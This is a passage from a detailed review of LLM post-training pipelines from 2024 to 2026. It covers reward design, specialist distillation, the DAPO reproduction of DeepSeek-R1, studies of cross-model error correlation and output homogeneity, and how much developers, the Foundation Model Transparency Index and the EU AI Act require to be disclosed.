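| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | described | not mentioned | described | not mentioned | described | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Qwen2 (2024) | described | described | described | not mentioned | described | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned |
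| Llama 3 (2024) | described | described | described | not mentioned | described | not mentioned | not mentioned | described |
| Gemma 2 (2024) | described | not mentioned | described | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Qwen2.5 (2024) | described | described | described | not mentioned | described | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | described | described | described | not mentioned | not mentioned | described | described | described |
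| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | described | described | described | described | not mentioned | described | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | described | not mentioned | described | not mentioned | not mentioned | described | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Qwen3 (2025) | described | described | described | not mentioned | not mentioned | described | described | not mentioned |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | described | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | described | described | described |
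| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | not mentioned | not mentioned | said not to be used | not mentioned | not mentioned | described | described | described |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | described | described | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | described | described | described |
| Motif 3 (2026) | described | described | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | described | described | described |
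| Beam (2026) | described | described | not mentioned | described | not mentioned | described | described | described |

Model-written supervised data was the first technique to become standard, and it has remained standard. Rejection sampling is less widespread but appears in reports from every year. Rule-based rewards appear in one of the six reports from 2024 and in all eight since. Model judges and specialist merging appear in all four reports from 2026. An earlier form of specialist merging was used for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, where specialist models wrote some of the supervised examples.

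Scalar reward models, by contrast, became less common. All seven reports from 2023 and 2024 describe one, as do three of the four from 2025, but none from 2026 does. DPO appears in four of the six reports from 2024 and in none of the others counted here, although OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5 still used it.

Separate safety reward models never became common. Reflection AI uses one, a judge that approves answers to harmless requests and refusals or redirections of harmful ones. Its report also devotes about 40 pages to safety, so the shrinking coverage in the later Meta and DeepSeek reports is not a general trend.

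The 2026 columns overstate the agreement because they cover only four reports. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, which are not in the table, had simpler pipelines without multi-teacher distillation, according to outlines by Lambert and Timbers. Only one of the 120 cells records an explicit statement that a developer did not use something, so the evidence for shared components is much better than the evidence for differences.

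### Differences in order and detail

Developers that all merge specialists still put reinforcement learning in different places:

| Model | Specialists | What the released model learned from | Reinforcement learning on the released model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | Specialists' answers | After merging |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than 10 | Full token distributions | None described |
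| Nemotron 3 Ultra | More than 10 | Probabilities of the tokens it wrote | Before merging |
| Motif 3 | 7 | Probabilities of the tokens it wrote | None described |
| Beam | 2 | Full token distributions | None described |

Motif Technologies trained seven specialists, each for a domain such as mathematics, long documents or professional work. It trained six with reinforcement learning and the seventh, for software engineering, only with supervised fine-tuning. Reflection AI trained two specialists, one for reasoning and agent tasks and the other for safety, accuracy and conversation. For some prompts, such as those with detailed instructions, it chose one of the two at random as the teacher.

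The two companies also disagree about when a model should admit that it does not know something. Both reward abstaining more than a wrong answer and less than a correct one. Reflection AI gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering scores higher on average only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Motif Technologies gives 0.333 for abstaining, which lowers that threshold to about 33%, ignoring its partial credit of 0.666. A model with a 40% chance of being right would therefore score higher on average by answering under Motif's rewards, but by abstaining under Reflection AI's.

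Developers also treat response length differently. For Korean chat, Motif Technologies gives an acceptable answer of 512 to 1,023 tokens three times the reward of one with fewer than 256. Reflection AI subtracts a penalty that grows with length.

Developers can reach opposite conclusions about the same setting. In the podcast on Interconnects, Timbers notes that the developers of Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 both changed the sampling temperature during training, but one recommends lowering it over time and the other recommends raising it.

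### The 2024 and 2026 claims

In *A recipe for frontier model post-training* (Interconnects, 2024), Lambert argued that a "new standard pipeline" had emerged, citing the reports on Llama 3.1, Nemotron-4 340B and Apple's models. Lambert identified four shared assumptions: models can write better demonstrations than people, preference training scales further than supervised fine-tuning, the best results take several rounds of training, and data filtering matters most.

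Raschka, who writes the newsletter *Ahead of AI*, reviewed Qwen2, Apple's models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and concluded that there was no single post-training recipe. Rejection sampling had become common, but developers differed on whether to use DPO or reinforcement learning. Apple, for example, trained separate models with several preference methods and used all of those models to generate candidate answers.

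Lambert's and Raschka's conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because Lambert explicitly told readers not to fixate on the choice of algorithm. The 2024 rows support Lambert on model-written data and reward models, which all six reports describe, and Raschka on DPO, which two of them do not mention. Some of the agreement also depends on how loosely terms are defined. Raschka counts Qwen2's online preference stage as rejection sampling, although Alibaba paired the best answer with the worst in that stage instead of training the model only to imitate the best.

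The standard pipeline of 2024 did not last. Lambert thought human preferences were the only human data still in use and expected the process to become online DPO once developers could automate it. Instead, DeepSeek had a model judge R1's helpfulness pairs in January 2025, and the companies in the table moved to reinforcement learning. Human judgments still had a smaller role. Reflection AI collected new human ratings on 200 to 300 prompts every two weeks to check and recalibrate its model judges.

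In June 2026, Lambert and Timbers wrote that the shape of a recipe had "changed more in the last year than in the prior three". The table only partly supports this. Between 2025 and 2026, scalar reward models disappeared and specialist merging went from one of the four reports to all four. But the change from 2024 to 2025 was about as large, as DPO disappeared and rule-based rewards became universal. DeepSeek-R1, which Lambert and Timbers treat as a turning point, came out 17 months before their review, so it falls in the "prior three" years.

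Their claim is more accurate about the overall structure than about the components. Earlier pipelines each took one main model through a sequence of steps, while the 2026 pipelines train several models in parallel. Lambert expects the parallel structure to last for years, but the 2024 standard lasted for months, which is a reason to be cautious about that prediction.

### Why the pipelines resemble one another

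The most direct evidence is of developers copying from published reports. Reflection AI says it followed DeepSeek-V3.2 in restricting training to the same likely tokens the model could choose from when it wrote an answer. It took its way of averaging the distillation loss from DAPO, a published variant of GRPO. Motif Technologies based most of its specialists' training on DAPO too, and clipped each token's probability ratio to between 0.8 and 1.28.

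Some citations don't show whether one developer copied another. Reflection AI sends a teacher's internal states to the training software instead of its full probabilities, and notes that DeepSeek-V4 does the same. Reflection AI may have borrowed the method, or the two teams may have solved the same memory problem independently.

There is also direct evidence of shared software and data. Motif Technologies built its supervised training set mainly from datasets in NVIDIA's Nemotron family. It ran reinforcement learning with NVIDIA's open-source NeMo RL and took its verifiers from NeMo Gym, a companion library. Reflection AI drew candidate software tasks from seven public collections, as well as from vendors and its own pipeline.

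Both companies used the math-verify library to compare mathematical answers. Reflection AI found that its version rejected some correct answers because of their notation, such as a square root typed in plain text, and accepted some wrong ones. It fixed these faults before training. Developers that used the library unchanged would all reward the same errors.

Developers can start from the same public material and still train on different data. Reflection AI rejected public collections of command-line tasks because their quality was too low. It also cut its pool of reinforcement learning tasks from several million to nearly one million.

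The evidence for the influence of common benchmarks is less direct. Reflection AI compares its merged model with its teachers on 15 benchmarks, and Motif Technologies compares its model with competitors on 15, nine of which are the same. One of the nine, AA-Omniscience, tests whether models avoid inventing answers. Both companies trained specifically for this, but they had an obvious reason to want this skill even without the benchmark. Reflection AI says it used a combined score from its evaluations as a target when choosing between versions of its conversation specialist. This shows that benchmarks can steer training, but not that they led the two companies to the same methods.

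The evidence for the organizational explanation is mainly testimony. Lambert says that papers never state explicitly how a company's structure affects its recipe, but thinks the effect is strong. In the 2024 article, Lambert quotes a member of the Llama 3 team who said that Meta's simple loop let people work separately on areas such as coding and mathematics and feed their data into it. This is first-hand evidence that the division of work influenced a pipeline. It also shows that a company can divide work by domain without distilling several models into one.

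Motif Technologies says it trains specialists because some verifiers take much longer than others and rewards vary more in some domains. In a single run, problems in one domain would affect the rest. If other developers had the same problems, they could have chosen specialists without copying anyone. The published reports can't show how much of the resemblance comes from shared problems.

### Shared errors across models

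Similar recipes could matter beyond engineering if they made different companies' models behave alike. The largest relevant study is by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

| Dataset | Models | Questions | Agreement when both were wrong | Agreement expected from random wrong answers |
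|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

The random baseline is easy to exceed because question writers include wrong options that look plausible, and even people answering independently would tend to pick the same ones. When two accurate models agree on an answer marked wrong, the answer key may be incorrect.

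Comparisons between pairs of models avoid some of this problem. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. Accuracy mattered more than developer on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13.5 points more often than two average models did. Sharing a developer raised agreement there by 2.2 points. Kim and colleagues did not include the post-training method in these main comparisons, so the results can't show whether similar recipes lead to similar mistakes.

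The result still matters for pipelines that use models as judges, because Kim and colleagues found that shared errors lead a judge to overrate models less accurate than itself. The effect is strongest for models from the judge's own developer, but it persists when the judge comes from another company.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even closer match in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, averaging 0.77. The average was 0.78 without the questions whose answers may have been in the training data. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, not the same 568 questions.

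The correlation is hard to interpret if an error means the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), because both forecasters' errors then subtract the same outcomes. Two forecasters could pick probabilities at random, independently of each other and of the outcomes, and their errors would still be correlated. The correlation would be about 0.86 if half the questions resolved as yes and each forecaster's probabilities had a standard deviation of 0.2. A fair comparison would need human forecasts on the same questions, scored in the same way.

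### Similar ideas in different words

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made similarity in open-ended writing a prominent concern. It reported that models repeat themselves and that different companies' models give strikingly similar answers. It measured similarity with embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects lie close together.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) questions that measurement because answers to the same prompt share a topic, which makes them look similar even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs with different ideas passed the original study's similarity threshold of 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so the shared topic may not explain the whole result. The paper does not settle whether the effect is real.

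A more detailed comparison comes from Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. They collected at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to each of 279 open-ended prompts, and compared them on 25 measures of meaning, wording and form. For each measure they calculated

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

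$D_{\text{intra}}$ is the average distance between two answers from the same model to the same prompt. $D_{\text{inter}}$ is the distance between answers from different models to the same prompt, and $D_{\text{random}}$ is the distance between randomly chosen answers. If $N$ is 1, answers from two models differ no more than answers from one model. If $N$ is 0, they differ as much as randomly chosen answers. For embeddings, the distances are 0.101, 0.176 and 0.895, so $N$ is 0.719 / 0.794, or about 0.91.

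| Measure | N |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embeddings) | 0.91 |
| Meaning, compared sentence by sentence | 0.81 |
| Use of lists | 0.70 |
| Answer length | 0.43 |
| Shared wording (BLEU) | 0.34 |
| Use of headings | 0.24 |
| Opening phrases | 0.12 |
| Closing phrases | 0.10 |

The models therefore expressed similar ideas but presented them differently. When annotators rated how similar pairs of answers were overall, form affected their ratings even after Qiu and colleagues accounted for meaning.

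They also followed five model families, including Gemma and Qwen, from 2024 to 2026. The distance between models changed significantly on 21 measures, increasing on 14 of them. Each model's own answers became more alike on 17 of 22 measures. So the models did not become more similar in every respect, even though developers' reports listed more similar components. With one model per family per year, the comparison can't show whether the pipelines caused either trend.

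### Pretraining or one another's outputs

Similar answers can have causes other than similar post-training. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of models' legal judgments, summarizes several proposed causes, including overlapping web data, the shared objective of predicting the next token, and overlapping alignment methods.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the similarity to pretraining. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 models after each stage of post-training. The answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO and reinforcement learning made them only modestly more similar.

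To test whether the supervised data had caused this, they fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 950 general examples plus 35 metaphors. One of the metaphors compared time to a sandwich, but when asked for a metaphor about time, the model never used the sandwich and compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. By contrast, adding one example of a comparison the model already favored raised that comparison's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic.

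Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning amplifies existing preferences but does not introduce new ones. That is too strong, because fine-tuning did eventually teach an implausible metaphor when it was repeated five to seven times. They also measured similarity within each model, not between developers. Their results would explain similarity between developers only if the base models had learned the same preferences, which is plausible because their web data overlaps.

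Developers also train on one another's outputs. NVIDIA trained on outputs from DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models, and Motif Technologies then used NVIDIA's datasets, so one company's answers can influence another's model through a third company's data. Models differ most in habits such as opening phrases and headings, which Qiu and colleagues found emerge during supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that borrowed outputs are not the main cause of similarity, since they would be expected to spread those habits. But developers may edit such habits out of borrowed answers, as Meta did with excess emojis and apologies in its own synthetic data.

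The similarity in meaning fits the pretraining explanation better, but none of these studies separates the causes. Separating them would require post-training two base models with each of two developers' recipes, then comparing the four resulting models on the same prompts.

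## What the reports leave out

An outside team could run that experiment only if it had both recipes in full. It would need the prompts and preference data, the instructions to annotators, the rubrics and judge prompts, the reward weights and the rule for choosing the final checkpoint. Someone assessing a model's safety would care less about batch sizes and more about what the annotators and judges counted as a good answer. No company in this comparison has published everything on the list, but at least one developer has published something on each item:

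| What an outsider would need | A report that gives it | A report that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Apertus 1.5: the pairs themselves | Gemma 3: not even their number |
| Annotator instructions | HelpSteer: a definition of each attribute | DeepSeek-R1: safety guidelines not printed |
| Judge prompts and rubrics | DeepSeek-R1: the helpfulness prompt | DeepSeek-V4: no example rubric |
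| Reward weights | Motif 3 and Beam: exact rewards for abstaining | DeepSeek-V4: no reward given for good judging |
| Post-training compute | DeepSeek-R1: processor-hours and cost | Qwen3: no batch size or answers per problem |
| Teacher identities | Nemotron 3 Ultra: outside models by name | Gemma 3: a "large" teacher without a name |
| Failed experiments | Nemotron 3 Ultra: distillation without a warmup, with scores | Llama 3: PPO runs without scores |
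| Choice of final checkpoint | Llama 2: reward models, then human raters | Llama 3: an average of an unstated number of runs |

Developers publish counts and formulas more readily than texts and data. For example, DeepSeek reported training R1's helpfulness reward model on 66,000 preference pairs but hasn't released them. Someone trying to replicate the model would know how many pairs to collect, but not what they should contain.

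A printed judge prompt is more informative. The one in *DeepSeek-R1* tells DeepSeek-V3 to write its own answer before comparing the other two, and to correct any mistakes it finds. V3 then considers whether each answer is helpful, relevant and concise. If a request is ambiguous, a clarifying question counts as more helpful than a guess. The prompt shows that DeepSeek wanted to reward brevity, whereas Motif Technologies gave longer Korean chat answers a higher reward. Readers can't make the same comparison for DeepSeek-V4.

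### From a long section to no report

Google DeepMind covers Gemma 3's post-training in a few paragraphs, naming the main methods but giving few of the numbers needed to repeat them. Meta describes Llama 3's post-training in a long section with separate parts on code, mathematics, other languages, long documents, tool use and factual accuracy. A team could use it to build a similar pipeline but not the same model, because Meta did not release the preference data.

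Peer review led DeepSeek to disclose more about R1. The company released a preprint in January 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* that September. In response to reviewers, it described the model in less humanlike terms and clarified technical details such as the kinds of training data, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The revised version also includes the judge prompt, the number of reinforcement learning prompts in each domain, the safety tests and many training settings, all missing from the preprint. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer of the paper and an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, said that without a norm of sharing such information, it becomes very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks.

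The revision also disclosed R1's training cost for the first time, at about $294,000, according to the Chinese news site Newsgd. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that IBM put the cost of post-training its Granite 3 8B model at $2 million. IBM's figure is nearly seven times as high, although its model has about 1% as many parameters as R1. The most likely explanation is that IBM included its experiments, while DeepSeek counted mainly the runs that led to the released models. Cost figures are therefore hard to interpret unless developers say what they cover.

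Some recent models have no full report. Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025 with a blog post and a model card. The post lists three steps (light supervised fine-tuning, online reinforcement learning and light DPO) and says that Meta removed more than half of the supervised examples because they were too easy. It doesn't give dataset sizes or explain the rewards. Alibaba's main Qwen3.5 models and Qwen3.8-Max also lack full reports. The component comparison therefore stops at Llama 3 and Qwen3 for these two families and can't show whether Meta and Alibaba now follow the 2026 pattern.

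### Attempts to reproduce R1

Missing details can change results considerably. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes an attempt to match one of DeepSeek's experiments. DeepSeek had applied R1-Zero's method to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model, and reported a score of 47 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The researchers ran plain GRPO on the same base model and got only 30. They then made five changes, one after another:

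| Training method | AIME 2024 score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | – |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 | +6 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 | +2 |
| Penalize very long answers gradually | 41 | +3 |
| Weight every token equally | 42 | +1 |
| Replace prompts that are always solved or never solved | 50 | +8 |
| DeepSeek's result | 47 | – |

Each change fixed a specific problem:

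- Plain GRPO punished answers that ran out of space, even if their reasoning was sound. The researchers first left these answers out of the training loss. They later added a penalty that grew from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens lost half a point.
- GRPO's usual clipping limit of 0.2 lets a token with a probability of 1% rise only to 1.2% before further increases stop counting. The model's answers to a prompt soon became nearly identical. Raising the limit to 0.28 gave unlikely tokens more room to grow and kept the answers varied.
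- Plain GRPO averages the loss within each answer first, so a token in a 10,000-token answer has a tenth of the weight of one in a 1,000-token answer. Long stretches of repetition or gibberish therefore received too little punishment.
- As the model improved, it solved more prompts every time, which left fewer to learn from. The researchers kept sampling until they had a full batch of prompts with both right and wrong answers.

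The researchers suggested that DeepSeek might have omitted critical details. DeepSeek's later revision supports this on one point. In it, DeepSeek gives the value of the clipping limit, which it says "plays a crucial role". The preprint showed the limit only as a symbol in a formula.

The comparison doesn't prove that omissions caused the whole gap of about five of the competition's 30 problems. The researchers used their own 17,000 prompts, with answers converted to whole numbers so that a program could check them reliably, and the different prompts could explain part of the gap. The gains in the table also depend on the order of the changes. DeepSeek had trained for about twice as many steps as the final DAPO run, which suggests that its settings were not ideal either. The DAPO run's score of 50 shows that DeepSeek's result was achievable, but doesn't confirm which methods DeepSeek used.

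Hugging Face started a broader reproduction, *Open R1*, soon after R1's release. DeepSeek had publicly released the model's parameters but not its training data or the code for preparing the data and training the model. Open R1 aims to build these missing pieces, including scripts for training models and generating synthetic data. The project's page describes it as a work in progress.

### What fully open pipelines add

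Fully open projects show how much more a developer can publish. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues released the supervised examples, the pool of judged answers, the preference pairs made from those answers, the training and evaluation code, and the charter of principles that guided the model's behavior. The report's appendices include the judge's rubric prompts and experiments with different judge models.

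They also released checkpoints from between the training stages. For the 8-billion-parameter model, anyone can download the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final stage based on the charter. Outsiders can test how the charter stage changed the model's answers without repeating any training. DeepSeek reported scores for three intermediate versions of R1, but outsiders have to rely on the tests DeepSeek chose. Even intermediate checkpoints show only what a stage changed in one particular sequence, not what would have happened if the developers had skipped it.

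The Allen Institute also releases the data, code and recipes for its models, including Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, but much of that data consists of answers from other developers' models. Tülu 3's public training set includes answers from GPT-4o, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how OpenAI trained GPT-4o to write them. The same gap exists for the Qwen and DeepSeek answers in OLMo 3's data and for Apertus 1.5's preference pairs. Models trained on such data can pick up habits whose origin their developers can't trace, even when their pipeline is fully open.

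NVIDIA is the most open of the large companies compared here. It has released the data and reward model for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and many of its training environments in the NeMo Gym library. For its latest models, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* lists base and post-trained checkpoints, datasets and training recipes among the releases. The listed checkpoints don't include the specialist teachers or the student before distillation, so outsiders can't measure how much of each teacher's skill the released model acquired.

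Such releases are unusual. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. In the podcast on Interconnects, Lambert says that even a fully detailed pipeline is hard to modify and study. Lambert would need to spend 20 hours a week on the details of a recipe to give its developers useful advice.

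### Accusations of undisclosed distillation

Developers commonly train their models on the outputs of competitors' models, and some do so openly. The disputes are about developers that may have done so without permission or disclosure. In January 2025, news reports said that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of using OpenAI's outputs to train R1.

DeepSeek responded in the revised R1 paper that it had pretrained R1's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books and had added no synthetic data. Some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include such answers in the final phase of pretraining. In exchanges with the *Nature* reviewers, it also denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

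Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the matter. DeepSeek's explanation is plausible because AI-written text is widespread online, so a model's resemblance to ChatGPT is weak evidence of deliberate copying. But outsiders can't check DeepSeek's denial because the company hasn't released its training data.

Anthropic made a more specific accusation in February 2026. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to Anthropic, some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude to grade answers against rubrics, which would have made Claude a source of rewards for reinforcement learning. If so, DeepSeek's descriptions of its model judges left out something important. However, Anthropic competes with all three companies, and it didn't release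 the account records it based the accusation on.

Timbers suspects that Chinese developers both distill leading closed models and train their own specialist models. Because a developer can do both, a report that describes the specialist models in detail may still omit distillation from another developer's model, and the rest of the report could still be accurate.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

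The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic measure of what companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how they build, release and monitor a flagship model. The latest edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies. Seven prepared their own reports, and Wan and colleagues compiled the other six, including those for Alibaba and DeepSeek, from public information. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

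The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. Meta's score fell by 29 points, to about half its 2024 level. Much of the overall fall may reflect stricter indicators, since 55 were new and only nine were unchanged.

Several indicators concern post-training, at least in part:

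| What the company discloses | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Types of safety measure added in post-training | 8 |
| Skills that post-training specifically targeted | 7 |
| Models that the flagship depends on, such as teachers | 7 |
| Measured effect of the safety measures | 3 |
| Cost of building the model | 2 |
| Code for training and running the model | 1 |

About half of the companies disclosed their training stages and objectives, a smaller share than in earlier editions. IBM met all 12 indicators about acquiring data, which include annotator instructions and sources of synthetic data. Google and Meta each met four, and Alibaba and DeepSeek each met two.

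None of the index's indicators specifically covers judge prompts, reward weights, failed experiments or how a company chose the final checkpoint. A company could score 100 and still leave out most of the details that separated plain GRPO from DAPO. The results also omit the most open developers in this comparison, because the index excludes nonprofit and academic developers such as the Allen Institute and the Apertus team, and NVIDIA declined to take part.

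### Why developers withhold details

Of the companies that declined to take part in the index, one told the researchers that it wasn't an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency didn't suit a company selling to businesses, and a third that its team was too busy. The second reason is hard to accept, because the three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers have more use for such information, since they take on some of a model's risks when they build products with it.

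Competition is a more serious reason to withhold details. Published methods help rivals, as when Reflection AI and Motif Technologies adopted techniques from DeepSeek-V3.2 and DAPO. But withholding a training setting may not protect an advantage for long. The DAPO paper appeared eight weeks after R1's preprint and reported a higher score with fewer training steps. Prompts and preference data are harder to recreate, so a company has more to lose by releasing them. NVIDIA has a different incentive because it sells the processors other developers train on and can profit when they copy its recipes.

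Legal risk probably explains many of the omissions about data. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. Naming a teacher model can also be risky, because OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their models' outputs to develop competing models. These reasons are understandable, but they also mean that information is most likely to be missing where a company may have broken a rule. Legal risk doesn't explain why reports also omit batch sizes and checkpoint criteria.

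Preventing misuse justifies withholding a small part of the material. If DeepSeek published the keywords that trigger its safety filter, users could avoid them. Publishing jailbreak prompts is also dangerous while they still work. But a description of who judged safety, and by what standards, would help an attacker much less. Anthropic and Google have both cited security as a reason to withhold some information, yet they disclosed enough about how they protect their models' parameters from theft to meet the index's standard.

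### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act partly avoids the conflict with competition by giving regulators more information than the public. Since August 2025, developers placing new general-purpose models on the EU market have had three main audiences for their documentation:

- The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request technical documentation in confidence. It must cover the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimize, the origin and selection of the data, and the computing power used.
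- Companies that build the model into their own products must receive enough information to understand its abilities and limits.
- The public must have access to a summary of the training content. The European Commission's template for it covers post-training data as well as pretraining data. It also asks developers to name any general-purpose models on the market that they used to generate synthetic data.

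Developers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. For models that pose a "systemic risk", they must document their adversarial testing and any alignment or fine-tuning. The Act presumes such a risk when training uses more than $10^{25}$ computing operations.

Free and open-source models below that level are exempt from the first two kinds of documentation if the developer publishes the parameters and basic information about the architecture and use. Their developers still need to provide the public summary and have a copyright policy. The Apertus team had already released documentation based on the EU template alongside its first models.

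The exemption could cover some very capable models. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token. R1's base model has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, a third of the threshold. If DeepSeek released a similar model today under an open-source license, it would not have to give regulators a technical file on its rewards or training methods unless the Commission designated the model as a systemic risk. It would still have to name the outside models that generated its synthetic data.
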